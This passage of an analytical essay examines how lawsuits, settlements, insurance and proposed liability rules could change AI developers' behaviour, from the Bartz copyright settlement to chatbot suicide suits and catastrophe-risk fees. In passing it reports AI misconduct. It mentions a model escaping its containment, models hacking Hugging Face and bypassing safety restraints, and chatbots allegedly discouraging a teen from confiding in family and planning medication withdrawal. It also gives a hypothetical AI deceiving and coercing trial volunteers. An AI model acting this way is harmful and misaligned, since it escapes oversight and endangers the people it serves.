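Some authors objected that this was too little, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, overruled them in July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the authors might have lost at trial, and even a win could have led to years of appeals. A multibillion-dollar verdict might also have violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, which limits punitive damages too.

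Anthropic pays in four instalments, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

| Deadline | Payment |
|---|---|
| October 2, 2025 | $300 million |
| After final approval, which came on July 20, 2026 | $300 million |
| September 25, 2026 | $450 million |
| September 25, 2027 | $450 million |

The first three instalments make up 70% of the total. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, authors were due to receive a first payment of about 70% of their awards, starting in the week of November 23, 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the settlement.

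Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so the settlement was about 0.8% of the company's value. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, the settlement was 0.1% of its value. The September 2026 instalment was about two and a half days of revenue. These comparisons understate how hard the settlement was to pay in 2025, when it equalled more than a tenth of the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised.

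The settlement had no visible effect on the pace of Anthropic's model releases. Alsup gave it preliminary approval on September 25, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, 2025), and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days later.

### Why copyright is different

A family that sues over a death has to prove that the chatbot caused it and that the developer should have foreseen the danger. The authors who sued Anthropic mainly had to show that it had copied their registered books without a legal excuse. Multiplying a fixed sum by hundreds of thousands of books also made the potential award huge, even though each individual loss was small.

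Buying the books would also have been an unusually cheap and effective precaution. At an assumed $20 each, seven million books would have cost $140 million. A company that buys its books cannot be liable for pirating them, so Δq is close to 100 percentage points. If P is 0.5 and d is 0.6 (both assumed), L\* is about $470 million, and the settlement was about three times that amount.

In hindsight, Anthropic should have bought the books. But when it made its largest download, in June 2021, it had raised only $124 million, so it could not have afforded to buy them all and had little money to lose in a lawsuit.

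By early 2024 Anthropic was preparing to buy printed books in bulk and scan them. Authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta, but the *Bartz* suit against Anthropic was still months away. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had become less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". This is some of the best evidence that the threat of liability can change a developer's behaviour before anybody sues it.

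The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies but not its models, so the company can still compete. Anthropic says it did not train any commercially released model on the two pirated collections. One objector wanted the court to order AI models deleted, which could have cost Anthropic far more than $1.5 billion, but the judge ruled that this went beyond the available remedies.

Anthropic also remained open to new claims, because the *Bartz* settlement covered only claims over past copying of the listed books. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and said the damages could exceed $3 billion. That is twice the *Bartz* settlement for about 4% as many works, because the publishers used the maximum of $150,000 per work.

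### Suits over deaths and injuries

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use. The Raines did not specify an amount of damages in their complaint.

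The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. If a jury awarded damages because of this, the case would directly test whether liability can get developers to spend more time on testing.

Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts four that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones. Many of these cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Google faces a suit claiming that its Gemini chatbot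 helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide (Common Dreams, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, 2026).

OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. It later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to minors, and postponed an "adult mode" planned for December 2025 while it improved its age estimation. This safety concern delayed one chatbot feature but not the development of a new model.

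If the parental controls cost an assumed $10 million and the other inputs match the earlier example of harm to chatbot users, L\* is about $120 million. Sixteen claims at $2 million each would total only $32 million. At $10 million each, which allows for punitive damages, they would total $160 million, and the controls would be worth their cost.

OpenAI also had reason to expect more claims. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Few of them would have a case against OpenAI, but even one in ten thousand would mean another hundred claims.

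### Character.AI

Character.AI is a start-up whose users talk to AI characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that his intimate conversations with its chatbots had led to his death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Other families sued too. News of a settlement with several of them came out in January 2026, but the companies did not disclose the amount.

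Before the settlement became public, Character.AI had already stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. For a company popular with teenagers, this was a much greater sacrifice than adding parental controls. But it does not contradict the prediction about frontier development, because Character.AI was no longer racing to build the most capable models. Its founders and dozens of other employees had left for Google in 2024.

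Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and is selling its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company has more than $50 million in debt and a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney. If nobody bids more, the sale will raise less than 40 cents per dollar of debt, before legal fees.

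Character.AI mentioned legal and regulatory problems when it announced the bankruptcy but mainly blamed development costs, so the lawsuits may have hurt it without being the main cause. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, and using that figure for K would have overestimated K about fifty-fold.

### Publicity, regulators and customers

The lawsuits were not the only pressure on these companies in the autumn of 2025.

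| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 26 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| September 2 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies about chatbots and children |
| September 16 | Matthew Raine testifies to the US Senate, and OpenAI announces its plan to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
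| October 13 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots |
| October 28 | Two senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| October 29 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chats for under-18s |

OpenAI made its promise a week after the Raines sued, so the suit probably mattered. But the suit was front-page news, and OpenAI would have had reason to reassure parents even if no court could award damages. Character.AI announced its change a day after the senators proposed a ban that would have forced it to do much the same thing. The company also said that regulators had been asking it questions.

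These pressures are hard to separate because lawsuits create some of the others. The Raines' complaint made their son's conversations public, which led to news coverage and testimony before senators. This supports the research Ramakrishnan cites on reputational harm. A suit over harm with no sympathetic victim, such as lost business income, might therefore change a developer's behaviour less than a suit over a death, even if the award were bigger.

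### Suits by states

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, acted negligently and created a public nuisance. The suit also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that these suits also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

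State consumer-protection suits resemble copyright cases more than ordinary tort suits, because a statute usually sets a maximum penalty for each violation. In Florida the maximum is generally $10,000 for a wilful violation. If a court counted 150,000 such violations, a number assumed here for illustration, it could impose a penalty as large as the *Bartz* settlement without having to put a dollar value on anyone's injury.

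*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that in September the state's attorney general requested a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. It could affect the race much more than a penalty, and it does not depend on L, K or an eight-year wait for damages. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would have to accept the delay whether or not delaying was profitable.

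Florida's request relies partly on OpenAI's own accounts of models that bypassed safety restraints, and the other states also cite the company's admissions. This is why Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating their own risks.

### The pause in August 2026

That summer, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Ten days later, it paused frontier training more broadly after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

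OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown. One was a security incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI did not give lawsuits as a reason.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked a released version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17, so the delay to Astra's release probably lasted no more than about three months. With sales running at $50 billion a year, and assuming the delay lost OpenAI 10% of them, three months would cost about $1.3 billion, not counting any lost lead. So OpenAI seems to have accepted a cost of about this size without a large judgment against it.

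Fear of liability may have contributed to the pause, since another intrusion could have led to lawsuits or criminal charges. But OpenAI also had another reason to stop, because a developer that cannot contain its models could lose control of its own systems and secrets. The pause is better evidence that safety concerns can slow a developer than that the threat of damages can.

### What these cases can show about a catastrophe

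Most of the precautions described here followed a death or a lawsuit. A company that learns this way can protect later users, but it would do little to prevent a disaster that kills a million people the first time it happens. Anthropic's move to buying books is more encouraging because it came before *Bartz*, but other developers were already facing similar suits then, and no developer has yet seen a rival pay for an AI catastrophe.

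There are also very few cases, involving a handful of American companies over about two years, and the same publicity and political pressure affected several of them at once. The terms of the Character.AI settlement are secret, and the Raines and the states may win a great deal or nothing. Nobody outside the companies can see which precautions they considered and rejected, so if a developer skipped a month of testing because damages were too small, this record would not show it.

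## Testing proposals to make liability larger or earlier

Two of the main proposals, punitive damages for near misses and a government fee for taking the risk, could make the catastrophe precaution discussed earlier worth its $15 billion cost. Both charge a developer for danger before any catastrophe happens, so nobody has to collect trillions of dollars afterwards. But both require an estimate of the danger, which nobody yet knows how to make well.

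The table shows the most that a developer worth $1.5 trillion would spend on that precaution, which cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The amounts are based on assumed inputs.

| Proposal | What it changes | Most the developer would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Nothing | $3 billion |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Raises L and brings payment forward (d) | Up to $35 billion |
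| Compulsory insurance, at the largest policies sold | Brings some of the cost forward (d) | $3.1 billion |
| Nuclear-style liability with a $200 billion cap | Raises P and d but lowers L | $1.3 billion |
| Making rivals share the bill | Raises K for victims | $3 billion |
| Government fee for the risk | Removes P, d and K from the calculation | Up to $100 billion |
| Personal liability for executives | Changes whose loss counts | $3 billion, or more if executives fear prison |
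| Taking the profits | Ties L to the prize | $6 billion |

### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging a developer for the risk of extinction when the conduct that creates it also causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for.

Weil imagines an AI system that has trouble finding volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the victims, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil would consider sending part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

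The same method puts a price on a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, at $10 million per death:

**1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion**

Anthropic could pay that from its cash. But $80 billion is the right award only if a near miss is certain to happen. If the chance of one is 50%, the developer expects to pay for only half the danger. Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct for this:

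**Punitive award = N × (plaintiff's compensation ÷ total expected compensation) × weight**

N is the expected uncompensable harm, here $80 billion, and the weight reflects how closely the incident is related to the catastrophe. If the developer should have expected a 50% chance of a $10 million incident, the total expected compensation is $5 million. The awards for that incident then total twice N, or $160 billion. The drug example leaves out this correction because it divides by the harm that actually happened.

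In the catastrophe case, the precaution cuts N from $200 billion to $100 billion. The next table is based on an assumed 50% chance that victims of a near miss are paid, after a wait of about three years (P = 0.5 and d = 0.7).

| Chance of a near miss | Saving if the award equals N | Saving if juries scale the award up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| 50% | $17.5 billion | $35 billion |
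| 20% | $7 billion | $35 billion |
| 5% | $1.8 billion | Nothing |

The precaution costs $15 billion, so it pays for itself in every row where it saves the developer more than that. Scaling fails in the last row because the developer could pay only $1.5 trillion, and the award would exceed that both with the precaution ($2 trillion) and without it ($4 trillion).

#### Legal obstacles

An $80 billion punitive award would be 8,000 times compensation of $10 million. At a ratio of 9:1, the award would be $90 million. The plaintiffs would also have to prove malice or recklessness. Almost all of the risked harm would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit, which is a problem under *Williams*.

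Weil replies that state courts and legislatures can drop the malice requirement, and that a statute would give developers fair notice of the new rule. He doesn't expect courts to act on their own, and told AXRP that they haven't followed similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell. A statute is more realistic, but a state legislature cannot remove a constitutional limit, so the proposal probably needs the Supreme Court's approval too.

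#### Unreliable estimates

If a jury put the extinction risk at one in 100,000 rather than one in a million, its award would be $800 billion rather than $80 billion. Weil would have jurors rely on experts and tests of the model to decide what risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before the release. He thinks random errors matter little if juries are unbiased, because developers respond to the award they expect. He adds that any safety policy needs a risk estimate, and that regulators have to make theirs before the system has failed.

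Juries' errors might not cancel out. If half of juries overestimated the risk tenfold and the other half underestimated it tenfold, the average award would be $404 billion, about five times the correct amount. Trout also doubts, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that such unpredictable awards would make developers careful, since they might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

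The economist Robin Hanson would restrict juries with a fixed formula that raises punitive damages for each danger sign on a checklist. Weil finds that formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one.

#### Missing or suppressed warnings

Some AI systems might either behave well or do enormous damage, giving no warning that a court could act on. Weil concedes that his proposal would work badly for these systems. He points out that a near miss doesn't have to happen, as long as developers think one is likely. In the example above, they would have to put the chance of a near miss at 43% or more for the precaution to pay for itself without scaling.

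A developer might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model to avoid only the kinds of deception that users notice. If every near miss led to a $200 billion award, cutting the chance of one from 50% to 25% would save $17.5 billion, as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe. Scaling removes this reward by raising awards as near misses become rarer, except when the developer eliminates near misses completely or reaches the limit of what it can pay.

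Weil's formula also gives more weight to an incident when working to prevent that kind of incident does more to reduce the large risk. Suppose two incidents cause equal injuries, but preventing the first kind reduces the risk of extinction five times as much as preventing the second. Without weights, each group of victims would get half of the $80 billion. With them, victims of the first incident would get about $67 billion and victims of the second about $13 billion. The developer would then gain most by fixing the more dangerous fault, provided juries could tell which one it was.

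### Compulsory insurance

A company pays its insurance premium before any harm happens, so an executive cannot leave the bill to a successor. The premium also reflects the insurer's estimate of the danger, which matters if the developer is too optimistic. But insurance does not make victims more likely to win in court, so a low P still keeps the premium low.

Even if the insurer used the lower discount rate of 4%, L\* in the cyberattack example would be about $360 billion, and nobody sells policies of that size. According to Trout, no company has more than $20 billion of cover, and Weil thinks the largest policies available are around $10 billion. With $20 billion of cover, removing a point of risk should lower the premium by about $84 million, enough to pay for four days of delay. In the catastrophe case, the saving would be about $73 million.

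Even a much smaller policy would be hard to buy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, priced at 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He thinks the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

Weil would require more insurance for more dangerous models and forbid a developer to release one until it had bought the insurance or raised enough capital to insure itself. The developer would have to wait, however valuable its lead was. But if insurers refused to sell the required insurance, only the richest companies could release these models.

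#### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the rules for American nuclear power to AI systems that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. Victims could not sue anyone else, such as the developer's customers, and the law would cap total liability.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company cannot pay more than it has and that unlimited cover would be too expensive. He also thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. He wanted the cap to be well above what developers could pay by themselves. With Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, a $200 billion cap would now be below what the company could pay, and would protect it from paying the part of any claim above that amount.

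Suppose strict liability raised P to 0.9 and the insurer discounted at 4%. L\* in the cyberattack case would be about $200 billion, which is the cap, but the attack did only $50 billion of harm. In the catastrophe case, the developer would be willing to spend only $1.3 billion because of the cap.

The original nuclear scheme, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is much smaller.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
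|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the top two layers at $15.5 billion. The surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion, the figure given in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is less than BP paid private claimants after Deepwater Horizon, and about 3% of L\* in the original cyberattack example.

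The cap was meant to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and it helped make insurance cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million of cover. At the rates Trout expects for AI, the same cover would cost $30 million to $50 million.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear any harm above the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe without the extra incentive that uncapped liability would give owners, but don't know how to do the same for AI. He therefore wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

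#### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful, but Trout concluded in 2025 that insurers can still reduce harm overall, especially when they cover rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Insurers work harder to prevent losses when they have a few very large policies rather than many small ones. Specialists do better than general insurers, and so do mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure.

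Trout would therefore require only the leading developers to buy insurance against named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each, and would not let them use their own captive insurers. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers did not. At an annual premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, roughly what a developer loses in ten days of delay.

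The nuclear industry provides some of the best evidence that insurers can judge unfamiliar risks. A 1981 analysis of nuclear insurance premiums found that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers later checked the accident record and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

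Insurers are bad at pricing dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of terrorism cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that insurers may have to set prices mostly by a company's size and type of business. In that case, an extra month of testing would not lower the premium, though an insurer could still refuse to cover a company that skipped it.

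#### Making rivals share the bill

Under Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), frontier developers would jointly pay any damages that one of them could not afford. Riskier companies would pay more, with risk estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue.

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were together worth about $4.7 trillion in November 2026, so victims could collect three times as much as they could from Anthropic alone. But the developer that caused the disaster would still lose at most its own value. The proposal would work mainly by giving rivals a reason to watch each other, as nuclear operators already do.

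### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can charge a developer for risking a $10 trillion disaster, even though no private insurer can cover one. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a compulsory fee for every large training run, based on the expected harm. In the catastrophe case, the fee would be $200 billion without the precaution and $100 billion with it. Spending $15 billion on the precaution would therefore cut the developer's fee by $100 billion, even if no victim sued or survived to sue. For extinction, the fee would really be a tax, since the government could not pay out either.

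The government would set the fee using a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Trout proposes scoring the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If most experts answer honestly, an expert does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

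Even honest experts can misjudge the risk. The estimates Gan collected of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 5% to 75%, so the choice of estimate could change the fee fifteenfold. The fee could also reward the wrong precaution. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a reactor's power output, so an owner could lower them only by building a smaller plant. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which would create the same problem unless the government also adjusted the fee for each developer's safeguards.

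Weil thinks AI risk is fundamentally difficult to tax because two AI models of the same size can pose very different dangers, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. He would rather set the charge after an incident, when more is known about the system.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a more conventional backstop, in which private companies pay the first layers of losses from a disaster and the government pays the rest. In return, the government could demand better security or a contribution to the cost. This would help victims get paid, but it would do little to deter a developer unless the contribution rose with the danger.

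### Personal liability for executives

Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the $1.5 trillion developer, a stake worth $1.5 billion. In the cyberattack case, the delay costs the developer $1.5 billion, so the executive's share is $1.5 million. With the same risk reduction, P and d as before, the executive would prefer the delay if they could personally lose $500 million from an attack.

The largest award in that example, $21.6 billion, would cost the executive only about $22 million if the company paid it. If victims could collect from the executive directly, they could take the whole $1.5 billion. Personal liability could therefore change this decision even though the same award against the company would not.

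It is less effective in the catastrophe case. The executive's share of the cost is $15 million, and the break-even personal loss is $7.5 billion, five times what the executive owns. The threat of prison could make up the difference for some people. A manager with $15 million in shares would have to consider prison as bad as losing $75 million, which is plausible, but a founder with $15 billion in shares would have to consider it as bad as losing $75 billion.

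American executives are already liable for wrongs they personally commit or direct, but not merely because they run the company. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets companies buy insurance for their executives and reimburse those who acted in good faith. Unless a new law prevented this, the company would often end up paying.

Criminal cases also tend to depend on what an executive knew. In 2015 Stewart Parnell, the former head of Peanut Corporation of America, was sentenced to 28 years in prison after his company knowingly shipped contaminated food linked to nine deaths. An AI executive who feared prison might demand better testing, or might avoid seeing the results to reduce the risk of prosecution.

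### Taking the profits

Courts sometimes order disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up what it gained rather than paying for what its victims lost. A developer that gained more by skipping a precaution would therefore owe more.

However, taking back the gain removes the incentive to skip the precaution only if the court does it every time. In the catastrophe case, skipping the precaution gains the developer an expected $15 billion. If a court acts only after a disaster, the disaster has a 2% chance of happening, the developer then has a 50% chance of paying, and payment comes eight years later. Discounted for the wait, the expected penalty is 0.4% of whatever the court would take. To offset the gain, the court would have to take 250 times as much, or $3.75 trillion. Taking the entire company, worth $1.5 trillion, would justify spending only $6 billion on the precaution. That is still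 more than strict liability would justify because, as with negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing.

American courts rarely order defendants to give up their profits for careless injuries. They mostly reserve this remedy for deliberate wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets or betraying a client's trust. In *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 fraud case, the Supreme Court limited the securities regulator to recovering net profits. A court would also struggle to determine how much profit came from skipped testing and how much from good engineering.

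A regulator can sometimes order a company to delete a product instead of paying money. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. An order to delete a frontier model would directly take away some of what the developer gained by winning the race, however much it could afford to pay. But models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so an order that came after years of litigation would destroy a model that had already lost most of its value.

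### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

American lawmakers have proposed both increasing and reducing liability, but the main state laws on frontier AI penalise poor reporting rather than harm. California's S.B. 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

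| Law or bill | Effect on liability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Treats software as a product and ends the option of capping a producer's total liability | Covers products sold from December 9, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Lets people sue over AI systems as defective products | Introduced September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, US Senate | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
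| CLAIM Act, US House | Makes it easier for outsiders to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Protects developers from some suits over professional use of AI if they disclose how their models work | Introduced June 2025 |
| Illinois S.B. 3444 | Protects developers that publish safety reports from liability for disasters they did not cause recklessly or on purpose | Introduced 2026 |

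The bills that make suing easier mainly raise P. Even if one of them raised P from 0.5 to 1 in the cyberattack case, L\* would fall only to $250 billion. For a developer that met its conditions, the Illinois bill would reduce L to zero in the most harmful cases, those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage.

Congress could also stop states from experimenting. A House draft released in June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a law might also block ordinary lawsuits, depending on its wording. Weil wants any federal AI law to expressly preserve them.

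In September, senators were discussing a federal duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block a model could delay a release even if the expected damages were small.

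### The case against larger liability

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious. Suppose a new model would bring society $100 billion of benefits, of which the developer would keep $20 billion, and would cause an expected $30 billion of harm. Under full liability, the developer would not release the model, although society would gain $70 billion if it did. Weil would deal with this by subsidising the benefits directly, because excusing developers from paying for harm rewards dangerous models as much as safe ones. This is a good solution if the subsidies are actually paid.

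Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because a $200 billion fee for a training run would use up nearly all of Anthropic's cash while costing a Chinese competitor nothing. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible. The United States could require insurance from any company that sells AI there, wherever it is based, but people could still download foreign models released for free.

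Larger awards also raise the cost of mistaken verdicts. If a developer faces a 1% chance that a jury will wrongly order it to pay $80 billion, its expected loss is $800 million before any discount for delay. If the chance of that mistake does not depend on how careful the developer was, more testing will not reduce the loss, and the developer can avoid it only by releasing fewer models or moving beyond the court's reach.
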